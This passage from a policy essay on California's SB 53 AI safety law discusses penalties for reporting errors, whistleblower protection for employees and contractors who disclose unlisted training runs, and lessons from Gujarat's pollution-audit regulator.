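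Compiling the reports costs little for companies this size, but the business groups' complaint about fines deserves more attention. They said a company could face a $1 million fine for a paperwork error, and asked for at least 60 days to correct a violation before the state could penalise it. They also wanted the 15-day limit for incident reports to be more flexible, because a company may not know all the facts by then.

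Sixty days is too long to correct the omission of a training run, since the example cluster could perform 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in that time, but it would be reasonable for a missing signature or a wrong version number. A rule could give companies 60 days to correct errors that don't affect a total, a date or a model's status, and a few days to correct all others. SB 53 already lets a company amend its first report of an incident. Its ban on misleading statements has the same good-faith exception as the Illinois act, so an honest mistake in an early report carries little risk for the company.

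### Protecting employees who report

Employees may be the most likely source of evidence about a training run that a company left out of its records. Suppose 30 employees know about the run and each has a 2% chance of reporting it to the authorities. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%. The penalty needed to deter a $10 million gain would fall from $50 million to $22 million. In practice, colleagues influence one another, so fear of retaliation could keep all 30 quiet.

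SB 53 protects employees who tell the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to the person who made a report, and share the reports every quarter with directors and officers other than those accused in them.

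However, this protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who schedules jobs on the cluster is more likely to know about an unlisted run but may not qualify. California's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report a violation of the law, but SB 53 doesn't require a list of training runs, so leaving one out may not be a violation. A law requiring interim reports would close this gap by making the omission illegal.

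Late amendments also removed contractors from the protection. The Assembly committee noted that this excludes external testers and auditors, who may be the first to see that a report is wrong. A contractor could still report a critical safety incident to the state, as any member of the public can, but SB 53 would not stop the developer from ending the contract.

The business groups opposed special protection for one industry, arguing that existing law was enough and that people would disagree about what counts as a "specific and substantial danger". Employees face the same uncertainty, because they have to judge in advance whether the law will protect them. A duty to file accurate compute totals and status dates would make that judgement easier, since an engineer can compare the report with the log. Protection should cover anyone who reports a mismatch, including contractors, even if they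 cannot show that it was dangerous.

### Regulators that do not use their reports

Gujarat's pollution regulator oversaw about 20,000 plants and expected their audits to be inaccurate, so it mostly reviewed them as a formality. Industry then went to court to have the audits abolished, arguing that the regulator did not follow up on them. It lost, but companies have a fair reason to resent preparing reports that the regulator ignores.

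The same regulator acted when it trusted its information. Duflo and colleagues linked 8,627 of its own inspections between 2008 and 2011 to 4,269 later actions, from warning letters to orders cutting off a plant's electricity. The new audit system probably reduced pollution because plants knew that the regulator punished serious violations and would now have better evidence of them. Accurate reports would have given plants little reason to change if the regulator had never acted on them.

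California could end up with unread reports as well. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to review the incident reports that developers send. The office must also protect developers' summaries of internal-use risk and restrict who sees them, but it does not have to review them. If nobody asks about a developer's summaries for a few quarters, the developer might put less effort into the next one.

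The office could reply to every report within two weeks, either with a question or to say it has none. It could also publish how many reports it received, how many it checked against outside evidence and how many needed correction, without naming the companies. If officials have not used a field on the form for two years, they should remove it, so that developers have less information to protect and fewer reasons to complain.
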